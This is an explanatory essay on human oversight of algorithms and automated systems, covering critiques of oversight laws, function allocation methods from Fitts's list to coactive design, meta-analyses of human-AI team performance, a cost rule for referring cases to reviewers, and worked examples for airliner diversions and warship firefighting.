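*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the draft AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

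"The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (Green, 2022) found that three common approaches to oversight all ask people for checks they mostly cannot perform. The first is to ban solely automated decisions, but an agency can easily comply by having someone click "approve". The second is to give people discretion to overrule the system, which they often use badly. Police in London thought that a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were, and American judges often overrode advice to release defendants and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The third is to require meaningful human involvement, for example by explaining the algorithm's output to the people overseeing it, but explanations don't reliably improve their decisions.

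Green also objects that promising human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useless unless it is allowed to affect sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

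A case in Detroit shows how leaders can shift blame to their subordinates. After police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators had been careless, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to get approval through a public process before they adopt it. This is sensible, because a trial with planted errors is a small burden compared with years of bad decisions. But his evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight. The question is therefore how well a particular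 group of people can check a particular system.

### Why keep a person who catches few errors?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several purposes a person can serve besides catching errors, including taking over when a system fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and being accountable for it. They recommend regulating the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly adding a person to a machine.

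One practical advantage is contestability, which means that people can challenge decisions that affect them and have them changed. Suppose software wrongly refuses benefits to 50 people, and an official who checks the refusals catches five of the errors. If 15 of the other 45 people appeal and bring payslips or medical letters, the same official might correct 12 of those cases. The official does better on appeal because the applicants supply evidence that the software never had.

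Appeals also matter to people who lose them. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, argues that courts and other bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what a prison sentence or the loss of benefits would mean for them.

Green answers that a right to appeal puts the burden on people the system has already harmed, many of whom lack the time or knowledge to use it. In the example, 30 people never appeal, and they may be the ones who most need the money. An agency could reduce this problem by explaining every refusal plainly and checking a random sample of cases itself.

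Contestability is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions about benefits, visas or parole, which an official can reverse, but a poor reason to keep a safety driver in a car or an officer approving air strikes, because the victims of a crash or a strike cannot appeal. Those operators have to prevent the harm, so the case for relying on them depends on how often they succeed.

Making someone responsible for a system is also less useful if that person has no power over it. The Detroit detective could have investigated more carefully, but only senior officials could have stopped the department from using facial recognition. Whoever answers for a system's repeated failures should be able to change it or switch it off permanently.

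## Dividing tasks between people and machines

People who can change a system have the most influence over it before it is built, when they decide which tasks to automate and which to leave to the operator. Human factors researchers call this decision function allocation and have been proposing methods for it since 1951.

### Fitts's list

In that year, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on the future of air traffic control. It contained 11 statements about what people did better than the machines of the time, and what machines did better than people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them all. In short form, they are:

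| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant parts | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
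| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows the list literally gives each function to whichever party does it better. On an airliner, the autopilot would hold a constant altitude, which takes thousands of small, similar corrections, and the captain would decide whether to fly around a storm, which takes judgement.

Several entries in the left column are out of date. Computers now recognise faces, store far more than anyone can remember, and learn general patterns from examples, which is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. If designers keep applying the list as machines improve, the operator's share of the work shrinks until it is the "arbitrary collection of tasks" that Bainbridge described.

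Fitts's 1951 report was more cautious than its famous list. It advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down, and it predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill. It also recommended giving operators active roles to keep them alert. Bainbridge made similar points in 1983. In 1962, Fitts called his attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

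De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it explains, simply and fairly accurately, which functions engineers have automated, and that people have wrongly judged it as a design method. This defence is reasonable, but a designer needs to know more than what other designers usually do.

### Why replacing one task changes the others

Nehemiah Jordan, an early critic of such lists, accepted in 1963 that their statements were correct but rejected comparing people with machines. He argued that if engineers can describe a human task in the same terms as a machine's, they can eventually build a machine that does it better, so the comparison always leads to removing the person. He thought people and machines were complementary because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the opposite.

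In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that a machine cannot replace a person at one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

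*Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) illustrates the objection with a naval example. A team leader on a warship supervises several operators, each of whom controls one part of a task. To save crew, designers automate two of these roles and assign one person to monitor both. This moves two jobs to machines but also creates a new job, watching two systems that rarely fail, which people do badly.

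The critics are right about this, but someone still has to decide whether software or a sailor closes a valve. According to De Winter and Dodou, the researcher Gavan Lintern replied that people who want to work with engineers cannot abandon function allocation. Cummings, in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), thought that the field had made little progress on the problem in more than 60 years. In 2019, Roth and colleagues favored the more modest aim of comparing several possible divisions of the work to see what each one sacrifices, according to *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024).

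### Choosing a level and checking the consequences

Parasuraman and colleagues built such a comparison into their four-function scheme. Their procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a provisional level of automation for each function: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.
2. Estimate how those levels will affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. If the effects are bad, change the levels.
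3. Consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. Change the levels again if necessary.

Some software, for example, helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Predicting which aircraft will come too close is mostly geometry, so it suits a high level of automation. The designers might then let the software choose which aircraft should turn. This reduces the controller's workload, but a controller who always follows the software's advice gets less practice at resolving conflicts, a risk that a panel of specialists raised in 1998. To limit this risk, the designers could have the software recommend solutions only when traffic is heavy.

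The procedure shows which consequences to look for but not how to weigh them, so a designer still has to judge whether a large cut in workload is worth a small loss of awareness. The FAA's design standard sets a much stricter test. It allows a function to be automated only if performance improves without any reduction in the operator's involvement, situation awareness or own performance. Read literally, this would rule out the autopilot, because it makes pilots less involved in steering. The test is more useful when applied to the flight as a whole, because a pilot who no longer steers can still navigate and plan.

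### What each party needs from the other

Some systems move tasks between the person and the machine during the work, for example when the operator becomes overloaded. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues built such systems and found it hard to know which tasks to move and when, because each change affected the rest of the work. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they proposed starting from interdependence, the ways in which the person and the machine rely on each other.

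Dividing a task to solve one dependency can create another. For example, a guide dog leads a blind person because the person cannot see obstacles. But the dog doesn't know where the person wants to go, so the person needs a way to direct it. A list of the dog's and the person's strengths would not reveal this second dependency.

Johnson and colleagues call a dependency "hard" if the task is impossible without it and "soft" if the task can be done without it but may go better with it. For example, a robot that cannot open doors has a hard dependency on someone who can, while a robot that can find its own way through a building has a soft dependency on a person who knows a shorter route. Designers who consider only hard dependencies may build a robot that can find its way alone but has no means of using the person's advice about the route.

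For each part of the task, the method then asks what each party must be able to do:

- **Observe.** Can each party see what the other is doing and what condition it is in?
- **Predict.** Can each party tell what the other will do next, well enough to plan around it?
- **Direct.** Can each party influence what the other does, by an order, a warning or a suggestion?

The controller at Überlingen could direct the Tupolev's crew, but he could not see that the Boeing's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) had ordered it to descend, so he did not predict that both aircraft would descend. Comparing the controller's abilities with those of TCAS would not have revealed this problem. Machines also need information about the people they work with. For example, a car that may ask its driver to take over has to observe whether the driver is awake.

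The method takes a lot of work because a task with ten parts produces 60 questions, three in each direction for every part, and each solution can create further dependencies. Johnson and colleagues tried it in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three disaster-response tasks. A competition is a tougher test than a demonstration in the designers' own laboratory, but it compares whole teams, so its results cannot separate the effect of the design method from the programmers' skill.

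### Are people and AI better together?

A company that combines people with AI usually hopes the pair will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how often this happens by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

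Hedges' g is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combined result at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

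The averages varied greatly with the kind of task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party alone (g) |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

One set of experiments illustrates the last two rows. An AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. This is plausible, and it implies that people who approve a machine's work will contribute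 less as machines improve.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the average loss is mostly evidence about that arrangement. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the experiments don't establish whether dividing the work helps. The benchmark is also slightly too demanding, because it uses the better of two measured scores, which favours whichever party was lucky.

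The most recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which the same researchers covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate is based on the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones.

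This time, there were signs that dividing the work helps. Combining people and AI gave better results in experiments where each handled different parts of a task than in other experiments, whether the comparison was with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. However, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The finding would be more convincing if a second team's analysis confirmed it.

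Neither analysis justifies removing operators from cars or aircraft. The experiments mostly measured average performance on a series of similar cases, while a safety driver is there for the rare case that the machine handles disastrously. But given these results, anyone who claims that adding a reviewer will improve a good system has the burden of proving it.

### A rule for referring cases

Instead of having a person check everything, a designer can let the machine decide most cases and refer the rest. Let p_m be the machine's error rate on a certain kind of case, p_h the error rate after a person has reviewed it, C the cost of an error, and K the cost of the interruption and delay. Without review, errors cost an average of p_m × C per case. With review, the cost is p_h × C + K. Referring the case is therefore cheaper when

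p_h × C + K < p_m × C

or, rearranged,

(p_m − p_h) × C > K

Suppose software settles insurance claims and gets 2% of them wrong, review lowers this to 1%, a mistake costs $10,000, and a review costs $50. Review prevents an average loss of

(0.02 − 0.01) × $10,000 = $100

per claim, which is more than $50, so the software should refer the claim. If the reviewers are overloaded and 1.6% of claims are still wrong after review, the saving falls to $40 and the software should decide alone. The break-even point is an error rate of 1.5% after review.

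p_h is the error rate of people using the AI's advice, not of people working alone. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and people using its advice were wrong 31% of the time, so referring cases to them would increase errors and would not be worthwhile, however much each error cost. In the bird task, errors fell from 27% to 10%, so review would be worthwhile if reviewing a case cost less than 17% of the cost of an error.

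Averages can also mislead. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims have unclear paperwork, and that the software makes most of its mistakes on these:

| Claims | Number | Software's errors | Errors after review | Saving per review | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 1% | 0.8% | $20 | No |
| Unclear | 100 | 11% | 5% | $600 | Yes |

The software's overall error rate is still 2%. Reviewing all 1,000 claims prevents $78,000 of losses and costs $50,000, a net gain of $28,000. Reviewing only the unclear ones prevents $60,000 and costs $5,000, a net gain of $55,000. The reviewers also have a tenth of the work, which keeps the queue short and makes overload less likely.

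Having software refer unclear claims to people works only if the software can recognise which claims are unclear. It will not refer a claim that it gets wrong with high confidence. A company can estimate how often this happens by having people check a random sample of the claims that the software did not refer.

The rule also leaves out considerations that are hard to quantify. A person facing deportation may be owed a hearing before a human judge even if software makes fewer mistakes. The law may require a person's approval regardless of the rule's result, as the Pentagon's instruction does for AI-written code in safety-critical functions.

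The rule also omits changes in skill, because it compares only today's costs. Reviewers who see only the strangest claims may forget what an ordinary one looks like, and p_h will rise. Sending them some ordinary claims for practice fails the rule's test now, but the later savings may exceed the added cost.

Finally, an average error rate doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered. Software with a 2% error rate could make 20 scattered mistakes in every 1,000 claims, or it could get every claim wrong one day in 50. The average cost is the same, but a thousand mistakes in a day may overwhelm the staff who correct them. A reviewer who relies on the same faulty database as the software will repeat its mistakes, so the $50 spent on the review won't prevent any of them.

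### Diverting an airliner

An airliner is crossing an ocean when a passenger has a heart attack, and the crew has to choose where to land. Combining the methods gives an allocation like this:

| Function | Machine | Pilots | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collects fuel, weather and runway data | Ask the cabin crew about the passenger | Pilots can see how old each weather report is |
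| Analyse | Calculates arrival time and remaining fuel for each airport | Find out which airports have a suitable hospital nearby | Pilots can change the assumed route or wind |
| Decide | Warns if the runway is too short or the fuel too low | Choose the airport | The warning gives its reason |
| Act | Flies the new route | Enter the route, check it and tell air traffic control | Pilots can see the planned turn before it starts, and cancel it |

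Fitts's list would also assign the arithmetic to the computer and the choice to the pilots. Checking the human consequences adds a reason not to let the computer recommend an airport first, because pilots might accept its suggestion without thinking about the hospital. The computer can still protect them from a bad mistake by warning them after they choose.

Leaving the choice of a diversion airport to the pilots takes time. If an aircraft is flying at 900 km/h directly away from the best airport, it covers 75 kilometres while the pilots discuss their options for five minutes. It then has to fly those 75 kilometres back, so it lands ten minutes later than if they had turned at once. That delay may be acceptable if a passenger is sick, but not if there is a fire on board. In a fire, the computer should show the nearest usable airport immediately. On quiet flights, pilots could also practise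 working out a diversion without the computer, since navigating is one of the skills they seem to lose.

### Fighting a fire on a warship

A missile hits a warship with a small crew and starts a fire in a machinery room. The ship has water sprays and a gas that puts out fires but would suffocate anyone in the room.

| Function | Machine | Crew | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Reads heat sensors, smoke sensors and cameras | Report what they see near the fire | Crew can tell a broken sensor from a cool room |
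| Analyse | Maps the fire and predicts its spread | Compare the map with reports | Crew can correct the map |
| Decide | Starts the sprays and shuts the ventilation | Decide whether to release the gas | Machine knows who is in the room; crew know which vents will shut |
| Act | Opens valves and runs pumps | Fight the fire where pipes or cables are broken | Crew can work the valves by hand |

The referral rule explains why the table splits the decision. Suppose the machine would be wrong to act 5% of the time, review would lower this to 1%, and the delay would let the fire do another $5,000 of damage. If a needless spray ruins $20,000 of equipment, review saves

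0.04 × $20,000 = $800

so the machine should start the spray at once. If a wrong release of gas kills a sailor, and the navy counts a death as a loss of $10 million, review saves $400,000 and a person should decide. These figures are invented, and the answer could change if the fire were close to ammunition, because the delay might then kill people too.

Frizell and Weir warn against letting automation run a warship's systems until battle damage forces it to hand control to an operator. The operator would face the problems Bainbridge described and might have firefighting only as a secondary duty. They also want designers to avoid having people monitor a system that is in control.

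A ship with a small crew can't realistically avoid both arrangements everywhere, because every task would then have to be one that people control or one that machines can handle in all conditions. The allocation in the table reduces the problem by giving the crew work from the first alarm, so they already know where the fire is if the pumps fail. But it requires enough people to carry hoses and turn valves. With a smaller crew, the ship depends on pipes, cables and sensors that the missile may already have destroyed.
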